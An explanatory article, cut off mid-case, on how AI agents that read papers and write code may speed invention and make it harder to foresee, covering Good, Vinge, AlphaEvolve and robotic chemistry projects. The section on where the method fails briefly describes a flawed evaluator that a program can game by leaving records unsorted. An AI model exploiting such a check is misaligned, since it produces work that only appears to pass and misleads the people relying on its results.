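# How advanced AI could speed up the invention of new technology, and why its inventions become hard to foresee

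## What does the claim say?

AI-driven invention is the use of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to devise new devices, materials, processes or programs that work. For most of the history of computing, people had the ideas and computers did the calculations. AI systems can now search the scientific literature, write programs and run them, which covers a good part of what many researchers do on an ordinary day. Some researchers argue that this will change how fast technology advances and also how far ahead people can see it coming. Their claim has two parts:

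- **Speed.** AI systems that gather literature and write code can do enough of the work of research to invent new products and systems, and they do it faster as they improve.
- **Foresight.** Once the ability of these systems exceeds the human level, people can foresee less of what the systems will produce.

Both parts of the claim are matters of degree. AI can do "enough of the work" while people still choose the problem, build the prototype or pay for the factory, and people who can foresee "less" may still foresee a great deal. Each part also has bolder versions, which are easier to refute.

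The systems in question are AI agents, which combine a language model with tools. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces text. When the model writes a command, a surrounding program carries it out, for example by running code or opening a web page, and returns the result to the model as text. The model then writes its next command. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, gives two commercial examples, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both use many of the tools on a person's computer and chain steps together, so they finish long tasks with far less human help than earlier models needed. An agent can also do laboratory work if one of its tools controls a robot.

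The claim about speed concerns inventions, meaning new devices, materials, processes or programs that work. Inventions differ from discoveries, which are new facts, and from products in wide use. In 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium nuclei can split. In 1942 a team in Chicago started up the first nuclear reactor, which was an invention. Reactors came into wide use only when electricity companies built them in large numbers, more than two decades later. Progress at one stage may not lead to progress at the next. An AI system might produce many new facts and no new device, and a device that works may wait years for a licence or a buyer.

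### Where the idea comes from

The idea is much older than current AI systems. The mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about it some thirteen years after publishing *Cybernetics*, his book on control and communication in organisms and machines. His paper *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* considers the possibility that learning machines would develop unforeseen strategies at a rate that would baffle their programmers.

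The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic version of this claim in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that they could keep it under control. He also wrote briefly about foresight, saying that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

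Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made Good's aside his central claim. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence as "a point where our models must be discarded". Vinge reported that novelists who tried to work out honestly where technology was heading had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

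Good and Vinge had no such machine to observe. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden and colleagues (2023) quote Good's argument and class all of this early work as speculation that had neither the formal framework nor the observations such large claims need. They think Martin Rees was reasonable to place Vinge "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe".

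Recent authors start from existing systems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI that can do the work of human researchers would probably bring a technology explosion, a large and sustained rise in society's rate of technological progress, perhaps fast enough to fit a century of progress into a decade. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and 20 colleagues (2026), some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, consider an earlier step, in which AI speeds up AI progress itself. They use Good's term "intelligence explosion" for an acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less, and they find preliminary evidence that it could happen.

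The claim about speed does not require an intelligence explosion, though one would make it much easier to believe. In their more conservative scenario, MacAskill and Moorhouse leave out any loop in which AI systems improve their own software, and they still expect a technology explosion.

The recent authors say less about foresight. MacAskill and Moorhouse list destructive technologies that people have long anticipated, such as bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology, and then add "technologies we haven't yet concretely anticipated". Chan and colleagues mention medical cures and atom-by-atom manufacturing among the likely benefits, and neither is a new idea. The claim that AI's inventions will be hard to foresee still rests mostly on the kind of reasoning that Good and Vinge began.

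### Why speed and foresight are separate

Technology can arrive fast and surprise hardly anyone. In a thought experiment, MacAskill and Moorhouse replay the last century at ten times its real speed, and the number of transistors on a computer chip then grows a million-fold in four years. In real time that is about forty years, or a doubling every two years, twenty times over. Few technologies have ever grown at such a rate. Yet engineers knew roughly what was coming, and Vinge remarked in 1993 on the "amazingly steady curve" of progress in hardware and based his own forecast on it. (What people would do with all those transistors was a good deal harder to guess.)

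Even technology that people foresee can cause trouble if it comes too quickly, because people do not think or deliberate any faster than before. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century with as much technological change as the last one, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day.

The transition from foraging to cities is the best example of technological change that is slow but impossible to foresee. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine someone describing cities of millions, flight, and all human knowledge in a pocket to hunter-gatherers 15,000 years ago. The hunter-gatherers could not have begun to picture any of it. Because the changes took thousands of years and each generation saw only a small step, the example is a weak illustration of shock. It does show how far technology can go beyond what people are able to imagine, even when it develops slowly.

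In a post on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted talk of a "Singularity" into three schools, which he called logically distinct. One is Good's intelligence explosion. The second, which he named Accelerating Change, holds in its strong form that technology follows smooth curves, so people can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive, even as change speeds up. The third is Vinge's school, which he named the Event Horizon. Its strong form holds that nobody can know what a superhuman intelligence would do without being at least as smart, just as a person would have to play at the level of the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it will move. On this view, the future after such minds appear is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky observed that the schools' core ideas support one another, but their strong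 versions tend to contradict one another. For example, anyone who extends today's curves to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, has rejected the strong form of the Event Horizon.

Vinge distinguished two ways of being superhuman. A "weakly" superhuman mind is like a human one but runs faster. "Strong" superhumanity would take more than speed, and he admitted that it was hard to say exactly what it would be like. He doubted that a dog's mind, even if sped up enormously and given a thousand years of experience, would reach a single human insight. The claim about speed needs only the weak kind, since a large staff of fast, human-level researchers could do decades of work in a few years and produce roughly what people would have invented anyway, only sooner. The claim about foresight, in its full form, needs the strong kind.

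The two are connected in one way, however. If research runs ten times faster, the next year brings inventions that would otherwise have taken ten years to arrive, and people usually predict less accurately ten years ahead than one year ahead. Speed alone therefore gives people less warning, even when every invention is of a kind they could have thought of.

Both parts of the claim can be true together. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. He expected it to quickly develop any technology that people can currently foresee, along with many others "of which we are as yet clueless". His long list of foreseeable technologies includes self-reproducing space probes and the elimination of ageing. On this view, unforeseen inventions would arrive alongside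 expected ones, rather than only after some date when foresight stops. How large a share they would make up is an open question.

### What would count as evidence

Engineers and computer scientists often treat invention as a search, and the search space is the set of all designs that the search could in principle consider. For example, proteins are chain molecules that cells build from twenty kinds of link, so there are 20¹⁰⁰ possible proteins with 100 links, or roughly 10¹³⁰. No laboratory could make more than a tiny fraction of them, and only a few would be useful for a given purpose. But the space is easy to describe, so a person can know exactly what an inventor has to choose from and still have no idea what the inventor will pick.

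An evaluator is whatever scores a candidate, such as a test, a simulation, a proof checker or an experiment. Sample records and a clock are enough to score a program that sorts records within seconds. For a new medicine, the decisive evaluator is a trial in patients, which takes years. Chan and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding to quick, checkable feedback, with models learning from whether their own attempts succeed. They add that progress in biology may depend more on feedback from the real world, which is slower, noisier or more expensive. Evaluators also differ in how trustworthy they are. A simulation, for example, scores only what its makers thought to include.

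The plainest evidence for the claim about speed would be inventions that AI systems searched for and designed themselves and that outsiders have confirmed to work, though even a long list of these would not settle the question of pace. If systems invent faster as they improve, a newer system with the same human help should reach a working design sooner than its predecessor or succeed on a harder problem. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring AI companies to report figures that bear on this from their own research, including the fraction of research contributions that AI systems produce and the extent to which computing power, data or slow experiments hold back progress. They note that much of the data exists only inside the companies. Comparable figures from medicine or materials science would be more useful here, because faster AI research is only indirect evidence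 about technology in general.

The claim would be less plausible if AI systems did more and more thinking about a technology, such as batteries, and it improved no faster than before. That would mean a lack of thinking was not what held the technology back. Chan and colleagues accept that even AI systems that are superhuman in all areas might not speed up technology significantly, because it takes time to run experiments, set up supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulation. MacAskill and Moorhouse list similar constraints, such as laboratory equipment, pilot plants and drug trials, but judge them too weak to prevent a century of progress in a decade. The broad form of the claim would also be less plausible if AI inventions kept appearing in programming, where evaluators are quick, but stayed rare in fields where evaluators are slow.

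The claim about foresight is harder to test. A surprising invention is weak evidence by itself, because human inventors surprise people too. If the claim is right, then as systems grow more capable, experts who know the problem and the search space should get worse at predicting the winning design, and should perhaps need longer to work out afterwards why it succeeds. Testing this requires recording their forecasts before the results are in, because almost any design looks obvious in hindsight. If the forecasts were as accurate for the strongest systems as for weaker ones, that would count against the claim. The claim would also be much weaker if known physical limits narrowed the possibilities enough for people to plan around them, or if people could use AI systems to see further ahead.

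No AI system yet surpasses people at everything, so the claim about foresight can only be tested in narrower cases. Chan and colleagues think that AI systems could become superhuman in particular fields, such as mathematics and cyber operations, long before they do so generally. The claim could be tested early in such a field, although a result from mathematics may not carry over to machines or medicines. A fair test also has to specify what people are supposed to foresee. An amateur who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict with some confidence that Deep Blue will win, a combination that later writers call Vingean uncertainty. Similarly, a forecaster may fail to guess an invention's design but be right about its purpose, performance or date.

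## How can reading papers and writing code lead to an invention?

An AI agent can help invent something by reading papers and finding links between published facts that nobody has connected before. It can also write code that turns a design into a program, which a computer can then change, run and score thousands of times without waiting for a person.

### Connecting facts that are already in print

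The best-known idea to come from reading alone dates from 1986 and involved no AI. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two sets of medical papers. One was about fish oil, which makes blood less viscous and makes platelets, the cell fragments that form clots, less likely to clump together. In one such study, von Schacky and Weber found that a major fatty acid in fish oil makes platelets less responsive. The other set was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes clamp shut in the cold. People with the syndrome tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump too easily. Together, the papers suggested that fish oil might help these patients. Swanson found no one who had published this idea, because researchers in the two fields hardly read each other's work.

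Some papers show that A (fish oil) changes B (the state of the blood), and others show that B plays a part in C (Raynaud's syndrome), so A might affect C. Reading produces this hypothesis, but someone still has to test it, because fish oil might change the blood too little to matter, or viscous blood might accompany the syndrome without causing it. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a randomized, double-blind trial that compared fish oil with an olive-oil placebo in 32 patients. Fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's on its own, but not in those who had it as a result of another disease.

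Swanson and others later wrote software to look for such links, mostly by finding words that two sets of papers shared. Word-matching misses links when two fields use different words for the same thing, and it turns up many coincidences. A language model handles both problems better because it can match "thick blood" with "raised viscosity" and use the surrounding passage to check whether a link makes sense. Given a search tool and the name of a disease, an agent can look up what goes wrong in the body, search other fields for substances that reverse those changes, and discard the ones that doctors have already tried. A patient librarian could do this for one disease, but an agent can repeat it for thousands and isn't limited to one specialty.

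In a recent case from mathematics, an AI agent used methods from a subfield that the project's human authors did not know. The agent, Google DeepMind's Aletheia, can search and browse the web, and it produced the mathematical content of a paper in arithmetic geometry, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't*.

### More combinations than anyone can test

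Swanson's suggestion is an example of recombination, which means making something new by joining existing ideas or parts. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman based a theory of economic growth on recombination. He compared producing new ideas to the way an agricultural research station breeds new plant varieties by crossing old ones. A successful cross can become a parent for further crosses, and a new idea can likewise be combined with others to produce more ideas.

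The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. A set of n ideas contains n(n−1)/2 pairs and n(n−1)(n−2)/6 triples, so 1,000 ideas give 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. A laboratory that tested a hundred combinations a day would need almost fourteen years to test all the pairs and about 4,500 years to test all the triples.

Suppose that one pair in a thousand works, and each working pair joins the stock as a new idea. Testing all the pairs of the first 1,000 ideas adds about 500 new ones. The stock of 1,500 then contains some 625,000 untried pairs, which add another 625 ideas. After two more rounds the stock has passed 6,000, but the last round took three million tests. In such an economy, people never run out of pairs to try. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limits to growth lie less in people's ability to generate new ideas than in their ability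 to process an abundance of them "into usable form".

Good combinations are also rare, which makes the problem worse. Jones (2021), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, also treats ideas as combinations and describes progress as a "march down an exponential tail". In an exponential distribution, each equal step up in quality is rarer than the last by the same factor, so the best of a million random draws is only about twice as good as the best of a thousand.

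A machine that only proposes ideas therefore adds to a backlog of untested ideas that is already too long. It becomes useful when it can also judge which combinations deserve a test, or when testing becomes cheap. Jastrzebski's *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* describes a 2026 chemistry project in which both happened. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 combined ideas from neighbouring parts of the field, and 10,000 experiments showed which combinations worked.

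### Designs that a computer can test

Testing takes the fewest resources when the design is a program, or when a program can describe how to build it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) defines the goal of searching for such a program as p* = arg max V(p). Here p is any program in the search space, V(p) is the score the evaluator gives it, and p* is the program with the highest score. In practice nobody can try every p, so the search returns the best program it finds.

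Programmers have bred programs this way for decades, keeping a population of programs, altering the better ones and discarding the rest. The hard part was altering them, because programmers had to write the rules for it by hand, and rules that suit one kind of problem may miss what matters in another. In 2023 Google DeepMind's FunSearch instead used a language model to make the changes. Because the model was trained on a great deal of working code, it can propose changes that a programmer might make. FunSearch could improve one function of up to 10 or 20 lines, and it typically needed millions of attempts from the model.

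Its successor works on whole files of hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of attempts. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a generate-and-test loop that runs as follows:

1. A person supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that the system may change. The person also writes the evaluator, a function that runs a candidate and returns one or more scores.
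2. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, together with any background that the person has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model proposes a change, usually by quoting a block of the old code and giving a new block to replace it. AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one for many suggestions and a stronger one for occasional better ones.
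4. The system makes the change and runs the new program through the evaluator. Easy tests come first, so that bad candidates fail before they have used much computing time.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores, and the loop returns to step 2.

The database keeps other programs besides the best one so far, because a search that built only on the best would soon get stuck making small changes to a single idea. AlphaEvolve avoids this by borrowing from two older methods. One divides the programs into "islands" that evolve separately, and the other keeps good programs of many different kinds. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions a program's length and complexity as traits that can tell the kinds apart.

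A user can also choose what to evolve. For many of the mathematical problems, the team evolved programs that search for answers instead of searching for the answer directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. Early programs made large gains from a poor start, while later ones specialised in fine-tuning. Jakob Moosbauer, a mathematician at the University of Warwick, thinks evolving search programs lets the approach work on a wide range of problems, according to Qubit's *Hatékonyabbá tette a Google szervereit az AlphaEvolve* (2025).

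The team removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which ones mattered. Results got worse when the model received the same starting program every time instead of building on earlier successes, and when the team used only a small language model. The second finding gives some support to the claim that AI systems invent faster as they improve, because a better model in the same loop produced better designs with the same amount of computing. But it comes from one task, the search for ways to multiply matrices.

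### What AlphaEvolve and its successors found

Computers constantly multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers, including when they run AI models. The method taught in school for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen published a method that takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and works for complex numbers, the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. Other methods use fewer than 49, but they do not extend to larger matrices in the same way. The search program that found the 48-multiplication method was the result of 15 successive changes to a standard program. AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes.

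The team then tried more than 50 open problems in mathematics. AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. Most of the gains were small. In eleven dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one, up from the previous record of 592.

The practical results came from Google's own computers. A data centre wastes capacity when a machine runs out of either memory or processing power while it still has some of the other. AlphaEvolve wrote a formula of a few lines that ranks machines for each incoming job, which recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Another of its programs made a key operation in the training of Gemini 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%. The automated search took days, while engineers would normally have spent months on that operation. Outsiders can check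 the mathematical results, which Novikov and colleagues published, but they have to rely on Google's own report of the savings in its data centres.

By 2026 AlphaEvolve had moved well beyond mathematics and Google's servers. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a company report on the first year, lists these uses among others:

- AlphaEvolve improved a program that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, and errors in detecting genetic variants fell by 30%.
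- It raised the share of cases in which a model of the electricity grid finds a workable solution from 14% to over 88%.
- It proposed quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier designs, which made it possible to run molecular simulations on Google's Willow quantum processor.

Google also opened the system to outside customers, first in a private preview and then in a general release in July 2026, according to an update to Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

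In AlphaEvolve, people decide in advance how the search picks earlier candidates to build on and how it keeps the candidates varied, and the language model only writes new ones. *AgentDiscover* (2026) distinguishes this from a few recent systems that let a coding agent run the search. Two projects from late 2026 show how much more of the work agents can do. Both involved programs for quantum computers, whose basic unit of information is the qubit.

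In October, researchers from Anthropic, Harvard and the company QuEra reported on quantum circuits that Claude Mythos 5 had designed. Claude wrote each circuit as a Python program, and an evaluator checked it and multiplied its number of qubits by its number of operations. In seven of eight tasks, Claude used fewer qubits and fewer resource-intensive operations than the best published design, according to The Vanguard USA's *Claude designs leaner quantum circuits in Anthropic study*. Reductions in the product of qubits and operations ranged from 4.1 times to more than 9,100 times.

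*Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) presented similar work by teams of Gemini 4 agents in November. Several teams worked independently on each problem. An idea had to pass a formal check before it could enter a shared notebook, and every four hours agents from each team met in a virtual conference to compare proposals (Infobae, *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo*, 2026). The agents cut the resources needed to run a circuit for studying nuclear fusion by a factor of 11.8, and those needed to calculate the arcsine, a routine many quantum programs use, by a factor of 290.

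These factors are much larger than a gain of one sphere in 593, perhaps partly because people have had less time to refine quantum programs. Human researchers have also greatly reduced the number of operations these programs need. Estimates for simulating one important cluster of iron and sulphur atoms fell from about 50 trillion operations in 2017 to about 340 million, but that took many research groups eight years. Both projects produced designs backed by strong evidence, but nobody has yet run the new circuits on a quantum computer.

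### From code to physical things

With a good simulator, engineers can test a design in software instead of on a physical object. Google's engineers could not try thousands of untested formulas on working data centres, so they built a simulation from past records of jobs and machines. Before installing the winning formula, they tested it on recent records that the search had not used. Measurements after installation confirmed the simulated gain. The same approach can work for a molecule or an aircraft wing, though the simulation is usually less accurate. Faster simulation also helps. The chemistry software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make its models of the forces between atoms run about four times faster, and one of its managers said faster models let companies screen candidate molecules in days rather than months.

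Simulation can narrow down the candidates for an invention, but someone eventually has to make it. In an autonomous laboratory, robots carry out experiments that software has planned, so an AI agent can write code that mixes real chemicals and get the measurements back as scores. Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, helped to build a system that made drug molecules using reactions designed by AI. He writes that it worked "only within narrow boundaries". In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, Coley (2026) calls today's best laboratories "fenced-in explorers", because they can only test hypotheses that their equipment can handle.

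A single system can both read papers and write code. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) adds automated research to a program-writing loop, so that ideas from the literature can shape the next round of programs. If connected to a simulator and a laboratory robot, such a system could in principle start from a published fact and produce a tested material. In chemistry, the laboratory work is by far the slowest step. Some molecules take months or years to make, and Coley reports that top-scoring AI designs often underperform once made.

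### Where the method fails

A generate-and-test loop is only as useful as its evaluator, and many fields don't have one that is easy to run. Novikov and colleagues call this the main limitation of AlphaEvolve and exclude tasks that need manual experiments. Even mathematics has this problem when answers are written in ordinary prose. In December 2025, DeepMind's researchers ran Aletheia on 700 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Only 6.5% of the answers that they could clearly evaluate were useful, and somebody had to sort those from the rest. The Gemini 4 teams avoided this by writing their proofs for Lean, a program that checks each step mechanically, but no comparable program can determine whether a drug is safe.

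Some evaluators are quick to run but reward the wrong thing. If a test measures how quickly a program sorts records but doesn't check their order, the highest-scoring program will be one that leaves the records as they were. Real cases are harder to spot. A method for multiplying matrices could be only almost right because of rounding in the computer, so the AlphaEvolve team forced the numbers to whole or half values before scoring, which made the check exact. Estimates of the resources a quantum circuit needs are also approximate, since the true amount depends on details of machines that don't exist yet. Writing a good evaluator can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), on mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, describes experts spending many months finding the constraints and rewards that would steer it to valid solutions.

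Relying on papers also has a weakness, because papers contain mistakes. An argument that A affects B and B affects C needs both links to be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true, and the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 64%. Even if both are true, the effect of A may not carry through to C. Language models can add their own mistakes. With web search, Aletheia made up far fewer papers, but it still cited real papers for things they do not contain. Models can also catch mistakes. Aletheia found a serious error that experts had missed in a cryptography paper.

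Papers also leave out much of what chemists learn by practice, such as how to handle a sticky powder or tell when a mixture looks wrong. An agent that has read every paper on a reaction may still lack what a technician knows. Coley compares the recipes that AI writes today to a classroom exercise in which children write instructions for a robot to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, and leave out steps so obvious that they don't think to include them. Robots could eventually collect some of this knowledge by recording their failed experiments, but a laboratory has to run those experiments first.

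### Can recombination produce anything new?

A system that rearranges existing knowledge can in principle produce something fundamentally new if the parts are small enough, despite the common objection that it cannot. Combining whole products gives things like a telephone with a camera in it. But every program is a combination of a small set of basic instructions, and every protein is built from twenty kinds of amino acid. A search that rearranges parts this small can in principle reach any program or protein, including ones unlike anything that exists. Weitzman and Jones would add that people also invent by recombination, so the objection, if it worked, would count against much human invention too.

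It is less clear whether AI systems reach the unfamiliar parts of the search space in practice. Qubit reported that Mario Krenn, who leads an AI laboratory at the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, considered AlphaEvolve the first successful demonstration that language models can make new discoveries. Buntz (2025), in *Why Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve incremental math and server wins could signal future R&D payoffs*, points to the problem of packing eleven equal hexagons into the smallest possible larger one. In the previous record, from 2015, the hexagons were lined up. AlphaEvolve tilted them at different angles and shortened the side of the outer hexagon by about 0.3%, which Buntz takes as a sign of design "beyond simply remixing training data". Although the arrangement was new, it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because mathematicians have long known that tilting can help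 in packing problems.

Claude's work on quantum circuits is a better test. In one of the eight tasks, a 53-hour run led to a new structure for the circuit. Older designs stored a record of each choice that the calculation had made, and Claude found a way to recover those choices from the numbers themselves. The researchers gave it an initial brief and occasionally prompted it to think more broadly, because in early experiments it had tended to prefer well-known approaches and doubt its own improvements. For the same reason, they made it develop several approaches in parallel. Staying close to the familiar is a weakness in an inventor, but people seem able to partly correct it.

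In all of these cases, people chose the problem and decided what counted as a better answer. Some of the largest advances in science did not come from improving a score on an existing test. Darwin's theory of natural selection, for example, changed which questions biologists thought worth asking. A loop that works towards a fixed score has no obvious way to do that, so the objection is partly right where progress needs a new concept. It is much weaker for most technology, because an engineer who wants a lighter battery or a faster chip already knows what to measure.

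## What have AI systems invented so far?

By the end of 2026, AI systems had helped develop a cheaper mixture for making proteins, a better version of a reaction that drug chemists use, and a new way to join two common kinds of molecule. All three count as inventions because they work in the laboratory, and the protein mixture is already on sale. A fourth result, a pattern in DNA that Anthropic announced in September 2026, is a discovery rather than an invention, and biologists dispute how new and important it is.

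People took part in all four projects. In the first, they decided almost everything except the amounts in a recipe, but in the later ones the AI had more influence over what to look for.

### A cheaper mixture for making proteins

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI began working with Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds robot-run laboratories, to see whether GPT-5 could improve cell-free protein synthesis. Manufacturers usually make proteins such as insulin by changing the genes of living cells. The cell-free technique instead runs the cell's protein-making machinery in a liquid mixture, so nobody has to alter a cell and wait for it to grow. The mixture has many ingredients, and their amounts affect the protein's yield and cost.

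People chose the technique and the test protein, an engineered version of one that makes jellyfish glow green. Joy Jiao, who leads life sciences research at OpenAI, calls designing the best experiment a "hard-hard problem" because an answer is hard both to find and to verify, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. Because this protein glows, the researchers could verify a mixture just by measuring light. They therefore had a quick way to evaluate GPT-5's designs before it made any.

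GPT-5 sent its designs from San Francisco to Ginkgo's robots in Boston, and took about an hour to analyse each set of results and propose the next experiments. The robots tested more than 36,000 mixtures in two months. The project cut the cost of producing the protein by about 40% compared with a benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. At the start, Jiao did not know whether the team could design a single experiment, and she recalls being somewhat surprised that the first results contained any protein.

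One of GPT-5's mistakes was to design experiments that called for a negative amount of water. The team had offered it new ingredients, and it cut the water to fit in as many as it could. Ginkgo's technicians noticed the problem and ran the experiments anyway, with a slightly larger total volume.

Jewett called the result "a pretty big deal", and his praise is more credible because the project beat his own laboratory's figure. Ginkgo also sells the mixture, so customers can test it. But the 40% figure applies to one protein, which biologists engineered to fold unusually well. The mixture may help less with proteins that are difficult to make.

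### An additive that chemists had overlooked

OpenAI's next laboratory project, with the company Molecule.one, gave the AI more choice. Molecule.one's system, Maria, combines AI models for chemistry with a robotic laboratory that runs thousands of reactions, each in a few millionths of a litre. GPT-5.4 supplied the ideas, and Maria turned them into detailed instructions, ran the experiments and returned the data.

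The project concerned Chan-Lam coupling, a reaction that uses copper to join a carbon atom in one molecule to a nitrogen atom in another. Many medicines contain such bonds. The carbon comes from a boronic acid, a compound whose boron group drops off as the bond forms. Sulfonamide groups appear in cancer drugs, antimicrobials and diuretics, but the reaction works badly when the nitrogen comes from a primary sulfonamide. Chemists can only test molecules they can make, so they may abandon a promising drug if the yield (the share of the starting material that becomes product) is low.

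OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes improving Chan-Lam coupling as GPT-5.4's starting goal. The model then picked primary sulfonamides as a difficult and valuable case. Scientists had also written the prompts, asking whether a given general strategy could improve a given type of reaction. The description on Molecule.one's home page, which credits GPT-5.4 and Maria with picking the research area, is therefore generous.

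GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals in three phases. After each phase, chemists read a short list of the best ones and gave the model further directions. According to Jastrzebski, who led the project for Molecule.one, the winning proposal began as an idea for a greener solvent and became a question about how the reaction works. It changed again when the chemists told the model to keep the same starting compounds and explore different reaction conditions. The chemists finally selected four proposals for the laboratory.

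One of the four was to add a mild oxidant such as TEMPO. TEMPO is a stable free radical, a molecule with an unpaired electron, and it readily captures other radicals. Chemists often add it to a reaction as a test, because if the reaction then stops, radicals were probably involved. In Chan-Lam coupling, they knew TEMPO mainly as this kind of test. GPT-5.4 seems to have connected this with TEMPO's use as a working ingredient in related reactions. According to Jastrzebski, however, the model predicted that TEMPO probably would not raise yields and included it mostly to provide information about the mechanism.

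Maria ran 10,080 reactions in two rounds. A chemist running three reactions per working day would need about 13 years to do the same. The first round compared ten oxidants across many pairs of starting compounds, and TEMPO stood out. GPT-5.4 analysed the data and proposed the second round, which showed that a much cheaper relative, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked almost as well. The price matters because the reaction needs about as much of the additive as of the starting compounds, whereas a catalyst would work in small amounts.

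Under the best conditions, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the share of reactions yielding more than 30% rose from 15.6% to 37.5%. Yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids and 83% of the sulfonamides. An average of 25% is still low, but the reaction now gives usable amounts of many molecules that it previously barely made. According to the preprint, part of the explanation is that TEMPO suppresses a side reaction that destroys the boronic acid before it can form the bond. OpenAI says the mechanism needs more study.

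People made only small corrections to the experiments. The largest was to rule out the solvent dimethyl sulfoxide, because the chemists feared it would react with some of the stronger oxidants in the comparison. People also prepared materials, helped with basic laboratory operations and wrote the paper. The project took three months, from the first prompt on 4 March to when the team sent its results to outside experts.

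Reactions in tiny volumes can behave differently from those in ordinary flasks, so chemists repeated 14 representative pairs by hand. TEMPO raised the yield in 11 of them and more than doubled it in eight. Four outside chemists then reviewed the preprint and considered the result new enough to publish. The use of TEMPO in this reaction may not have been entirely new, however. In *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* (Buntz, 2026), Piotr Byrski, the head of Molecule.one, called it "underexplored" and said nobody had tested it broadly before. He also said there was no plan to release the raw data from the robotic experiments, but any well-equipped laboratory could still check the central claim by following the team's published protocols.

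The other three proposals give a rough idea of the failure rate. OpenAI reports that experiments supported two and refuted one, though analysis is still under way. The four proposals were selected from thousands, with chemists making the final choice, so three successes out of four is less impressive than it would otherwise be for untested ideas in chemistry.

Jastrzebski's account also limits how much credit the model's reasoning deserves. He thinks that if fewer experiments had been available, GPT-5.4 would probably have given its TEMPO idea a low priority and never found the effect. He adds that its explanations of the chemistry were sometimes unclear or simplistic.

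### A new reaction in one vessel

The next project tested whether AI could choose which reaction to invent. Robotic laboratories had already done well when people chose the target. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Google DeepMind gave one a list of 57 materials, and it made 36 of them. On 2 October 2026 Google and Molecule.one connected Gemini 4 Argon to Maria and asked for ideas. The dates and most of the details come from Сизов (2026), *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report.

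The request was open-ended, but the researchers gave the system some direction. They suggested, for example, that it consider new reagents that might make a new reaction possible. They also required a "one-pot" procedure, in which every step takes place in the same vessel. This saves money because chemists do not have to purify the product of each step before starting the next.

Within three days the system had an idea and a detailed plan. It would start with two kinds of compound that every chemistry supplier sells: primary amines, which contain nitrogen, and aldehydes, which contain a carbon atom bonded to oxygen. A standard reaction, reductive amination, would join them through the nitrogen atom, forming a carbon–nitrogen–carbon chain. A second step would remove the nitrogen and let the two carbon atoms bond directly. Chemists already had ways to delete nitrogen atoms, a kind of precise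 change to a molecule's framework called skeletal editing. The new part was doing both steps in one pot, as a general way to link carbon to carbon. Many drugs and drug candidates contain the resulting structure.

On 12 October Maria spent 30 minutes planning 384 experiments, each with two different starting compounds. Chemists adjusted the plan, and two days later the robots carried it out. The analysis took another six days and showed that some promising intermediate products had formed, but the nitrogen was still there.

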